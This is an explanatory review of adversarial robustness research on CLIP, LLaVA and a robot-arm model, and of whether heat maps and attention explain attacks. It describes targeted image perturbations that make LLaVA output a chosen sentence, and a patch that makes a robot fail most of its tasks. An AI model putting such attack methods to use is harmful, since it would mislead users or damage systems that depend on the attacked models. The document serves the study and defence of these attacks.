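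Croce and colleagues compared CLIP models with human judgments on clean images. In the NIGHTS data set, people saw a reference picture and chose which of two others was more similar to it. Ordinary CLIP matched their choices 87.2% of the time, the FARE version 90.6% and the TeCoA version 92.3%. None of the models was trained on such choices. Robust training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but on this task it slightly increased CLIP's agreement with people.

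Ordinary CLIP also produced interpretable pictures when Croce and colleagues optimised 32 randomly shifted, recoloured and partly masked views of the image together, much as the multi-resolution attack had produced pictures of Cambridge buildings with an ordinary model. The robust encoders still gave better pictures, with much less fine noise. Croce and colleagues preferred plain optimisation for their main results because nobody averages over 32 views when using CLIP to compare images, so pictures made that way reflect a slightly different model.

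### How LLaVA writes text from an image

LLaVA generates text, whereas CLIP can only score text it is given. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder to divide the picture into patches and produce a list of numbers for each. A small network called a projector then converts these lists into the format a language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted patches with the user's question and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

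Training usually has two stages. The first trains only the projector, using images with captions. The second, called instruction tuning, trains the projector and the language model together, using questions and answers about images.

For an image *x*, a question *q* and a target text with tokens *y*₁ to *y_T*, a targeted attack lowers

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x+\delta,\; q,\; y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

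Each term is calculated as if the model had already produced the earlier words of the target. Those words can make the next one likely with little influence from the image, as when "crashing" follows "Financial markets are". The image has to influence the opening words much more, because a model asked to describe a motorcycle would not normally begin with "Sell".

### Adversarial training in both stages

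In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a CLIP model from scratch on about a billion web images, aiming for more robustness than a short fine-tuning can give. The attack perturbed images to make them match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learned to match them to the right ones. Image size and attack strength increased over three rounds, ending with four attack steps at 8/255.

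They then built a LLaVA model on this encoder and attacked it again during instruction tuning, using perturbations that made the model predict the wrong next token. The most robust version was trained against five-step attacks at 8/255.

The order of training matters. When Wang and colleagues tried adversarial instruction tuning on top of ordinary CLIP, the model collapsed, evidently because a language model can't learn to answer correctly from features that no longer have much to do with the picture.

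The targeted test used six strings and ten photographs per string, and each attack ran for 5,000 steps. People judged whether the model had produced the target. The last column gives the CIDEr score, which measures how closely the model's caption matches captions written by people. On the same photographs at 4/255, the most robust model scored 107.8.

| Image encoder and training | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 | Caption score at 16/255 |
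|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.7 |
| FARE | 1.7% | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| TeCoA | 0% | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' CLIP, normal instruction tuning | 1.7% | 55.0% | 18.3 |
| Both stages adversarial, tuning at 4/255 | 0% | 20.0% | 41.2 |
| Both stages adversarial, tuning at 8/255 | 0% | 3.3% | 37.0 |

The 3.3% is two successful attacks out of 60. A more detailed table in the same paper records a third, which would make the rate 5.0%. Either rate is far below the ordinary model's. Most of the improvement at this budget comes from the second stage, since 55% of attacks still succeeded with the robust CLIP alone.

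A model that hardly uses the image is difficult to control through it, so it will look safe on this test. Wang and colleagues suspect this partly explains TeCoA's low figure, because the TeCoA model had the worst captions of all the robust models at 4/255, a budget at which no attack on any of them reached its target.

### Letters in the attacked images

Wang and colleagues published some of the images attacked towards "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing." On the ordinary model, a larger budget made little visible difference. The changes were easier to see on the robust models, and at a budget of 16/255, the images made on the two doubly trained models seemed to show at least parts of the sentence as lettering.

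The attack's objective does not specify letters. For the target "beaver", an attack can draw the animal, but a falling stock market has no comparable appearance, so a picture of the words may be the closest visible target. A limit of 16/255 also allows enough contrast to form letters. Raising the pixels of a stroke by 16 and lowering those around it by 16 gives a difference of 32 levels, an eighth of the brightness range. At 4/255 the difference would be only 8 levels.

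The visible words did not usually make the attack succeed. For this sentence, the attack succeeded on three of ten photographs with the model tuned at 4/255 and on none with the model tuned at 8/255. The lettering made on the most robust model therefore came from failed attacks. On the ordinary model, the attack always succeeded at 4/255, with no reported lettering. Attack success rate can't be used to measure visibility here, because the two can move in opposite directions as the model becomes more robust.

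An attack that draws partial letters may fail because more of the sentence must be visible to change the model's output than the attack can draw within the 16/255 limit. It may also fail because the model can read the letters but still describes the scene. A person shown a photograph of a motorcycle with faint writing across it would say "a motorcycle with some writing", and the test would count that answer as a failed attack.

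The most robust model rarely produced the sentence the attacker wanted, but the attack still harmed its captions. Its caption score fell from 107.8 at 4/255 to 37.0 at 16/255.

One printed caption suggests an intermediate outcome. In an attack at 8/255 towards the same sentence, the FARE model described a photograph of a motorcycle at the roadside as showing "a Sellwood sign". The model seems to have taken the first word of the target, "Sell", for writing in the scene. This is a single caption, and nobody reports whether a person could read the word in the image.

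The type of sentence may also matter. The two successes that both tables agree on came from a target beginning "A person suffers", which reads like an ordinary caption. A target that looked like a line of program code succeeded on no robust model except FARE. This fits the idea that the language model helps the attack when the target text is likely, but with only ten photographs per string, the evidence is only suggestive.

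The evidence for the lettering itself is a handful of pictures. Wang and colleagues describe it cautiously and do not report how often letters appear or how many are legible. They also knew the target sentence before they looked. Dujmović and colleagues showed how much the available answers can influence what people report in meaningless images, and a known sentence is a much stronger hint than a list of four labels. A proper test would be to show the attacked photographs to people who have not seen the target sentence and ask them to write down any words they can read.

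### Where robustness stands

The lettering appears on unusually robust models. To build more robust models, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, took large image classifiers already adversarially trained on web-scale data, and trained a projector and language model to work with them. On the COCO captioning test under attack at 4/255, their best model scored 76.6, against 35.1 with FARE and 3.6 with ordinary CLIP. On clean photographs it scored 110.4, below FARE's 117.3 and ordinary CLIP's 126.5.

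Before building these models, they checked whether a simple linear map could translate each classifier's features into CLIP's. The large classifiers passed. Smaller ones, adversarially trained only on ImageNet, fell below 60% accuracy on every data set under attack, even at 1/255. So a classifier can be robust at its own task and still lack features that connect reliably to language.

In June 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared a wider range of encoders in LLaVA-1.5, a small and by now old model. The best ones had learned from attacked images paired with text and had skipped the later fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. These are averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, under a strong untargeted attack at 8/255:

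| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on images and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Robustness has improved a great deal since FARE, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still cut even the last model's captioning score by more than half.

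Malik and colleagues confirm that adversarial instruction tuning fails on ordinary CLIP. The tuning lowered the captioning score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the model with no robustness. Wang and colleagues let the image encoder keep learning slowly during this stage, but Malik and colleagues found that updating the encoder reduced the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

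The two papers also differ on FARE. Malik and colleagues report that targeted attacks at 8/255 largely succeeded against it, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 1.7%. Malik and colleagues ran their attacks for 10,000 steps instead of 5,000, chose other target captions, and used a FARE encoder retrained on larger images. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The gap is still a good reason to treat the 3.3% as the result of one particular attack. A longer attack on the same model might also produce more complete lettering.

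Another result from Malik and colleagues helps explain why attacks on ordinary models leave nothing visible in the image. Adding random noise to an attacked image before the model processed it raised ordinary LLaVA's performance from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models. The noise also raised the similarity between the features of attacked and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71. Perturbations that random noise disrupts this easily are probably fine patterns of pixels, whereas a word written in strokes several pixels wide should survive the same noise. Adding noise fails as a defence against an attacker who fully adapts to it.

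### Why letters might be an efficient target

CLIP is unusually sensitive to writing in images. If someone puts the word "Goose" on a photograph of a cat, CLIP will often label the photograph "goose". Researchers call this a typographic attack, and it needs no gradients.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, traced this weakness to particular attention heads in CLIP's vision transformer. They added words to images and looked for heads whose output depended mainly on the patches with the words. For a head and a direction *u* in its output, they measured the influence of patch *j* on token *i* as

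$$A_{ij}\,\big(V_j(u) - F_i(u)\big)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $V_j(u)$ is how much of *u* the patch contains, and $F_i(u)$ is how much of *u* the head passes on in total. The formula has the same form as the sensitivity of S3TA's answer to its attention scores.

Nobody knows in advance which direction represents writing, so Liu and colleagues drew many random directions for each head and kept those whose influence fell on the added words. A random draw is much more likely to find such a direction in a single head than in the whole network, because a head works with far fewer numbers.

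Liu and colleagues then intervened in the heads they had found. For classification, they moved all of the class token's attention in those heads onto the class token itself, so that it gathered no information from the patches. For models like LLaVA, which may not use a class token, they set the heads' output to zero. They report that both changes substantially reduced the effect of added words, without any retraining. This is better evidence than a map alone, because switching the heads off changed the model's behaviour.

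If some attention heads convert letter shapes into meaning, an attacker can exploit them by following the gradient. A few well-placed strokes may change the features more than the same amount of perturbation used to draw a scene, especially when the target is a sentence that describes nothing visible. This would also fit the small details of text that Croce and colleagues recovered from stored features, which show that robust training doesn't remove CLIP's ability to represent writing.

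The link is still a guess. Liu and colleagues studied words placed on an image, not perturbations, and they did not use the doubly trained models that produced the lettering. The link could be tested by finding the corresponding heads in one of those models, switching them off, and repeating the attack towards "Sell your stocks". If the letters disappear or the attack produces something else, these heads were the reason for the lettering. Otherwise, the gradient must be producing the letters by another route.

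### Heat maps that light up for an invisible target

Several studies of targeted attacks on vision-language models include attribution heat maps of the attacked images. To make one, a researcher replaces the class score in Grad-CAM with a score for a text. For CLIP, this score is the similarity between the image and the text, and for a model like LLaVA it could be the log-probability of an answer.

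Zhao, Pang and colleagues published such heat maps in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). *Chain of Attack* (2024) and a 2025 study of attacks on the projector include similar maps. The maps highlight regions of the attacked images for the target text, although people see no target in those images.

It is tempting to read the bright region as the place where the attack has hidden a picture of the target. The calculation doesn't support that. In a simple classifier that averages its last grid of *Z* cells and applies a linear layer with weights $w_k^c$ and a constant $b^c$, the Grad-CAM weight of channel *k* is $w_k^c/Z$. Adding up the map over all cells, before setting the negative values to zero, gives

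$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{Z}\, A^k_{ij} = y^c - b^c$$

The map distributes the class score across its cells. Any attack that raises the score must therefore raise the map somewhere, whether it adds a dog's ear or static that excites the same channel. Vision-language models are more complicated, and the equation doesn't hold exactly for them, but the same reasoning applies. A bright map for the target text shows little more than that the attack worked.

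The way researchers display heat maps can exaggerate the effect. Plotting software often rescales each map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour. A map with a maximum of 0.02 then looks as intense as one with a maximum of 2, so even text with hardly any support in the image gets a bright region.

With the robust models, by contrast, parts of the target sentence seem to be visible in the image, but the model mostly fails to produce it. Wang and colleagues published no heat maps of those images, so we don't know whether a map for the sentence would fall on the letters. The map could well be faint, since the sentence's score stayed too low for the model to write it. If so, the map would be brighter where people see nothing than where they can read words.

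A heat map therefore can't show that the target is visible in a region or that it is absent from it. The only direct test of visibility is to show the highlighted region to people who don't know what the target is.

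## Tests of the maps: when they locate the cause and when they do not

A map might still show which part of an image caused the wrong label, even if it can't show whether people would see the target. Researchers can test this by swapping parts of the attacked and clean images. Suppose a map of an attacked photograph highlights a clump of branches. If the error depends on the changes to those branches, putting the original ones back should restore the correct label. If those changes are enough to cause the error on their own, copying only the attacked branches into the clean photograph should produce it.

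Most of the maps described so far were not checked with either test. Much of the evidence on how far to trust such maps comes from other settings, including networks that process text.

### Can different attention weights give the same answer?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, 2019) studied recurrent networks that use attention over the words of a text for tasks such as judging film reviews. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

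Jain and Wallace found that attention weights mostly correlated weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. When they shuffled the weights among the words without changing the rest of the network, the output often barely changed. They also searched each text for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output almost the same, and found them for many texts. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste", but a very different set gave practically the same score.

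Different attention maps can produce the same output because attention computes a weighted sum. If three locations have values of 1, 1 and 0, the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give 0.8, though the maps peak at different locations. In a recurrent network, each word's value already contains information about its neighbours, so many words can substitute for one another. The same can happen in an image model, where each cell's value depends on a wide area of the photograph.

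Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for each text, whereas a real network computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. They also pointed out that an answer can have more than one valid explanation.

In their own tests, they first set all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the network as a baseline. On some data sets it was about as accurate as before, so attention wasn't contributing much there and those data sets can't settle the dispute. On the others, they trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This worked to some extent, but it was harder than finding new weights for one text at a time.

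They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that reads every word without context. This network was more accurate with the original network's weights than with equal weights and, on most data sets, than with the second network's weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

Explaining an attack by a shift in attention usually requires showing that different weights would have changed the answer, which is the claim Jain and Wallace tested. This is a stronger claim than that attention weights can be informative, for which Wiegreffe and Pinter make a good case. Zoran and colleagues report neither of two experiments that could test the stronger claim for S3TA's bloodhound maps. In the first, a researcher would record the weights at all sixteen steps on the clean photograph and impose them while the model processes the attacked one. If the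 model still outputs "bloodhound", the shift in attention wasn't necessary for that answer. The second would impose the attacked weights on the clean photograph to show whether the shift was enough to produce it.

### Heat maps that survive a scrambled network

Attribution heat maps have a more basic problem, which Julius Adebayo and colleagues exposed in 2018 in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A map that explains a network's answer should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. To test this, the researchers replaced the weights of an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and recomputed the heat maps at each stage. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

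Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps still showed a crisp outline of the object after the researchers randomised the higher layers, which turn features into a class. A simple edge detector produces similar pictures without any training.

Itazuri and colleagues used guided backpropagation to compare ordinary and robust networks. A difference between the two sets of maps could still be real, since robust training also changes the early layers, but it would be weak evidence of how either network chooses a class. Their tests with filtered photographs are much better evidence.

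Passing the test means only that the map depends on the trained weights. Grad-CAM passes it and can still highlight the wrong place.

### Attention on blank background

In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues described a different problem in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. The attention maps of several large vision transformers had bright spots on patches of plain background, such as sky or a wall. In the model they studied most closely, these spots came from about 2% of the tokens, whose vectors had roughly ten times the magnitude of the others.

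Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the unusual ones contained. The unusual tokens were worse than normal ones for predicting their patch's position or pixels, but better for predicting the class of the whole image. The transformer seems to overwrite unneeded patches with information about the whole image. When they added a few spare tokens, called registers, the bright spots disappeared.

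A token in the background may hold information about the object, so a bright spot there doesn't have to mean that the model is using the background. If an attack moves attention from a dog to a patch of sky, the sky's pixels might have nothing to do with the error.

Robust training can create another kind of background attention. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary CLIP with FARE, a version fine-tuned to keep its features stable under attack. In the first attention block, the class token in ordinary CLIP attended to the edges and textures of objects, while in FARE it attended to white or featureless areas, often in the background.

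In ordinary CLIP, the first attention block's output for a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 with its outputs for 500 random photographs. In FARE, the average was 0.95, so this part of the model produces almost the same output whatever the photograph contains. The outputs still differ somewhat, because a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, which makes the part of the output that differs about a third as long as the part that matches.

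These figures describe the block's output, not its attention map, which can change while the output stays nearly the same. White areas lie in different places in different photographs, so the map's peak can move from one photograph to the next. But white patches have much the same values wherever they are, so the weighted sum hardly changes, as in the example with values of 1, 1 and 0.

Nie and colleagues suggest that white areas are a safe place to look because a small perturbation has little effect on them. A pixel already at 255 can only get darker, which at least halves the attacker's range. But this can't be the whole explanation, since many photographs contain no white areas.

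They also replaced ordinary CLIP's embedding layer, which turns patches into tokens, with FARE's. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0% on a set of object photographs. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%. Most of FARE's robustness on these photographs evidently comes from its first few operations.

Then they removed the first attention module's dependence on the image altogether. They took ordinary CLIP, blurred its input slightly, and replaced the module's output with a constant, which was a scaled copy of what a robust model's module outputs for a white image. The patches still reached the later layers through a connection that bypasses the module. Average accuracy on 16 sets of clean images was between 64.5% and 65.7%, depending on which robust model supplied the constant. Unmodified CLIP averaged 69.8%, and FARE averaged 56.2%.

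A map of the attention weights in that first block, laid over a photograph, would still look like any other, but it would explain nothing because the model discards what the weights produce. FARE is less extreme, but there is little reason to trust its first-block maps as a guide to what determines its answers. The common practice of averaging maps from all layers mixes maps like these with those from the blocks that matter.

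The study's robustness figures are less convincing. FARE's average accuracy falls from 56.2% to 52.8% under AutoAttack at 4/255, a surprisingly small drop that may mean the attack was weak. The similarity measurements and the accuracies on clean images don't depend on the attack.

### Patches, where the cause is known

An adversarial patch lets us check whether a map locates the cause of an error. The attacker changes only the pixels inside a small region, so we know independently of the map that the error must start there. A perturbation spread over a whole photograph provides no such location to check against.

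Early researchers held that patches work because they are conspicuous enough to draw the network's attention. Several defences rely on this idea and search heat maps for the patch. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested it with patches that people can barely see. They altered a square covering 14% of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make four networks classify the photographs as "toaster", and succeeded more than 99% of the time. They also surveyed 28 people with a machine-learning background, 82% of whom were familiar with adversarial examples. Participants identified the altered image in only 4.2% of pairs.

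Dutta and Zhang then computed a Grad-CAM map of each attacked image and checked whether its highest point lay inside the patch. It lay outside in 53.7% of images for ResNet-50, in about 72% to 73% for VGG16 and a small Swin transformer, and in 81.3% for a larger Swin transformer. The average was 70%, so looking for the cause at the highest point would usually have led to pixels the attacker had not changed.

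A point chosen at random would fall inside a patch of this size about 14% of the time, so the peaks fell inside the patch about twice as often as chance. But the attack used Grad-CAM to choose the patch's position, favouring places where the map for the correct class was already high, so some of those peaks may have been there before the attack. Repeating the count on the clean photographs would show whether they were.

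The figure may also overstate how badly the maps fail. In a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's grid has only 7 by 7 cells, so a peak just beyond the patch's edge could be a near miss. The description of the test also doesn't specify which class the maps were for. A peak outside the patch is a failure to locate the cause if the maps were for "toaster", but it may be correct if they were for the original object, as with the dog and cat maps in the photograph labelled "airliner".

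Defences that look for conspicuous patches failed against a nearly invisible one. One such defence, Jujutsu, reduced the success rate of an older, garish patch to zero, but the nearly invisible patch still succeeded on 99.8% of images. This matters to anyone who hopes to find attacks by looking at heat maps.

In another patch attack, the attention did go to the patch. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Their patch was 32 pixels wide and covered about 2% of the view from the robot's wrist camera. They optimised it on 696 camera frames and then used the same patch in all their simulated tests. It made the robot fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do. A patch of random pixels made it fail only 3.7%, so covering part of the view does little harm by itself.

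For one task, picking up a black bowl, Tae and Lee extracted the model's softmax attention weights from the word "bowl" in the instruction to the wrist image and averaged them over all layers and heads. On the clean image, the region where the patch would go received 1.7% of this attention, less than the 3.5% expected if attention were spread evenly. With the patch in place, the region received between 28% and 33% in the first three steps.

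The robot's failure probably depended on the content of the patch as well as the attention the patch drew away from the bowl. In five recorded episodes with the patch, the gripper closed after about four control steps on average, while the unattacked robot waited until about step 46. A robot that had only lost track of the bowl might wander or miss, but there is no obvious reason for it to close its gripper so early.

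Tae and Lee measured how often a random patch makes the robot fail, but not how much attention the patch receives. If this harmless patch also took 30% of the attention, the shift in attention couldn't explain the failures, but that explanation would be much more plausible if it took only 3%. A direct test would block the attention from "bowl" to the adversarial patch's tokens and see whether the robot recovers. The published attention measurement also covers one task and only the wrist camera, though the robot has a second camera that might still show it the bowl.

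### Restoring, isolating and transplanting a region

For an ordinary attack on a photograph, the researcher has both the clean image *x* and the attacked image *x* + *δ*. Let *M* be a mask that is 1 inside the region a map highlights and 0 elsewhere. Three tests follow from this:

$$x_{\text{restored}} = x + (1-M)\odot\delta, \qquad x_{\text{isolated}} = x + M\odot\delta, \qquad z_{\text{transplanted}} = z + M\odot\delta$$

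The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first image removes the perturbation from the highlighted region and leaves it everywhere else. If the correct label returns, the attack needed that region. The second has the perturbation only in the region, and if it gets the target label, the region was enough. The third adds the same piece of perturbation to a different photograph *z*, which shows whether it works without its original surroundings. (After each addition, the software clips the pixel values to the valid range.)

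Menn and colleagues ran a version of the second test. They kept only the part of their perturbations inside the object's outline, or only the part outside it, and the inside part did far more damage. They used the objects' outlines rather than an attention map to choose the regions, but the same procedure would work for a map.

If a perturbation barely succeeds, restoring any region of the image may make it fail, so restoring a random region of the same size is an essential control. The test can also miss regions that together caused the error. If an attack has drawn two dogs and either is enough to produce the wrong label, restoring only one leaves that label in place, so neither region looks necessary. Recording the change in the model's scores, as well as the label, helps with both problems.

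Many masking experiments have no clean image to restore from, so they cover the region with a grey or black patch. The network may never have been trained on images with such patches, and the patch's edges may change the output. Restoring the original pixels mostly avoids these problems.

In this hypothetical example, with invented numbers, the map and the tests disagree. An attack changes a photograph of a kettle until a classifier labels it "owl". People can see a faint owl in the curtain. The heat map for "owl" gives the curtain 55% of its total brightness and the edge of the tabletop only 5%. The margin in the table is the "owl" score minus the "kettle" score, so a positive margin means the classifier's label is "owl".

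| Image | Margin (invented) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | −6.0 | Kettle |
| Attacked photograph | +4.0 | Owl |
| Attacked, curtain restored | +3.1 | Owl |
| Attacked, random region restored | +3.0 | Owl |
| Attacked, table edge restored | −1.2 | Kettle |
| Clean, perturbation on the curtain only | −5.0 | Kettle |
| Clean, perturbation on the table edge only | +0.5 | Owl |

The map highlights the curtain, where the owl is, but restoring the curtain has no more effect than restoring a random region. The table edge is necessary and sufficient for the label, even though the map is nearly dark there.

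A real network could behave like this. In its deeper layers, the features in the curtain's cells depend on pixels far outside the curtain, so changes at the table edge could produce the activity that the map displays on the curtain. PGD could also draw an owl that the attack doesn't need, because it takes full steps even where the gradient is weak. In this example, a bright map on the visible target would look convincing but locate the cause in the wrong place.

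### Pasting in a natural photograph

Transplanting a perturbation tests the effect of its exact pixels, including any patterns too faint to see. Researchers can test whether the visible feature matters by replacing it with an ordinary photograph of the same thing, which contains none of those patterns.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, did this with an ordinary ResNet-50. They first needed attacks that people could describe, so they changed the internal activations of an image generator instead of individual pixels. The generator produced a patch covering a sixteenth of the image, and they optimised the patch to work on many photographs and in many positions. Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured balls.

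This suggested that the network associates a bee near coloured balls with a fly. But the patches might have worked because of hidden patterns rather than the visible balls. To test this, the researchers looked for natural objects that resembled the balls and pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network, which had given "bee" a probability of 55%, now gave "fly" 97%. In another case, pasting a blue object into pictures of Indian elephants made the network label them as African elephants.

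An attribution heat map could have highlighted the coloured balls without showing that a traffic light would work too. Pasting the photograph tested a prediction about images that weren't involved in the attack. The effect also doesn't seem to come from pasting in general, because when Casper and colleagues used photographs of randomly chosen target classes as patches, the network gave the target class an average probability of only 0.24%.

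The published successes are selected, however. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches, and they show the six images out of fifty on which the chosen patch raised the target's probability most. Some impressive results would turn up by luck in that many attempts. Casper and colleagues call the evaluation a proof of concept, which seems right. Comparing the average increase over all fifty images with the average increase from unrelated objects of the same size would be much more informative.

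The traffic light also shows that a visible feature can cause the target label without looking like the target, since it looks nothing like a fly. The equivalent test for S3TA's branches would be to paste a small natural photograph of a bloodhound into the background of the bird picture. If the label changed, a dog in that place would evidently be enough to fool the model. That still wouldn't prove that the much fainter dog in the branches was enough, so the researcher would also need to restore the branches.

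### Masks that limit what the classifier receives

All these tests examine a map after the model has answered. Another approach is to make the map part of the model, so that the classifier receives only what the map lets through. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a network to produce a mask *M* for each image, with values between 0 and 1, and a ResNet-18 to classify the result:

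$$x_{\text{masked}} = M\odot x + (1-M)\odot N$$

Here *N* is random noise with the same mean and spread as the image, chosen because a black or grey area would look less like the classifier's training images. The training objective rewards correct answers on both masked and unmasked images, pushes most mask values close to 0 or 1, and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It also penalises differences between the classifier's features for the masked and unmasked images, so that the masked image can substitute for the whole one.

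On ImageNet, the classifier was 68.0% accurate on masked images and 69.8% on unmasked ones, compared with 70.2% for a normal ResNet-18. The gap was larger on the small images of CIFAR-100, where the classifier was 67.0% accurate on masked images and the normal network was 75.5% accurate. When the researchers moved ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds, the masked version was more accurate than the normal network (60.0% against 57.2%). The mask probably removes some of the misleading background.

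Formby and colleagues tested whether the masks also explain the answers on *unmasked* images. For each of 500 images, they added pixels to plain noise in the mask's ranked order and recorded the probability of the predicted class. They also did the reverse, replacing pixels of the full image with noise. They compared the results with an occlusion map, which covers each part of the image in turn and measures how much the probability falls. The score is the average probability over the whole process, so a good map scores high when pixels are added and low when they are removed. The masks scored 57.5% for adding and 16.0% for removing, compared with 57.2% and 18.7% for the occlusion maps, which is a small advantage at best. For the first 20% of pixels, the occlusion maps were better at finding the ones that mattered.

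The masks do have one clear advantage over a heat map. If the classifier gives the same answer on the masked image, the information that got through was enough for that answer, because the classifier had nothing else, though it may not all have been needed. The masks let through about half of the image on average, so a small cause could be anywhere in a large area. And because the two networks train together, the first could in principle encode its own guess in the shape of the mask, and the classifier could then use the outline as well as the pixels inside it.

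Formby and colleagues suggest comparing each image's answers with and without the mask. If the answers agree, the visible region was sufficient, and if they differ, something outside it influenced the unmasked answer. This would be a useful check on an attacked photograph. If the classifier labels a wallet "beaver" both times, and the mask keeps the beaver's head, then the head and anything else left visible were enough to produce the error.

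But they didn't test any optimised attacks. Their "adversarial" images are natural photographs that are difficult to classify, and on these the network with masks reached 2.1% accuracy, against 2.0% for the normal network. The mask generator is itself a neural network that takes the attacked image as input. An attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation and change the mask along with the label, so the mask would need the same tests as any other map.
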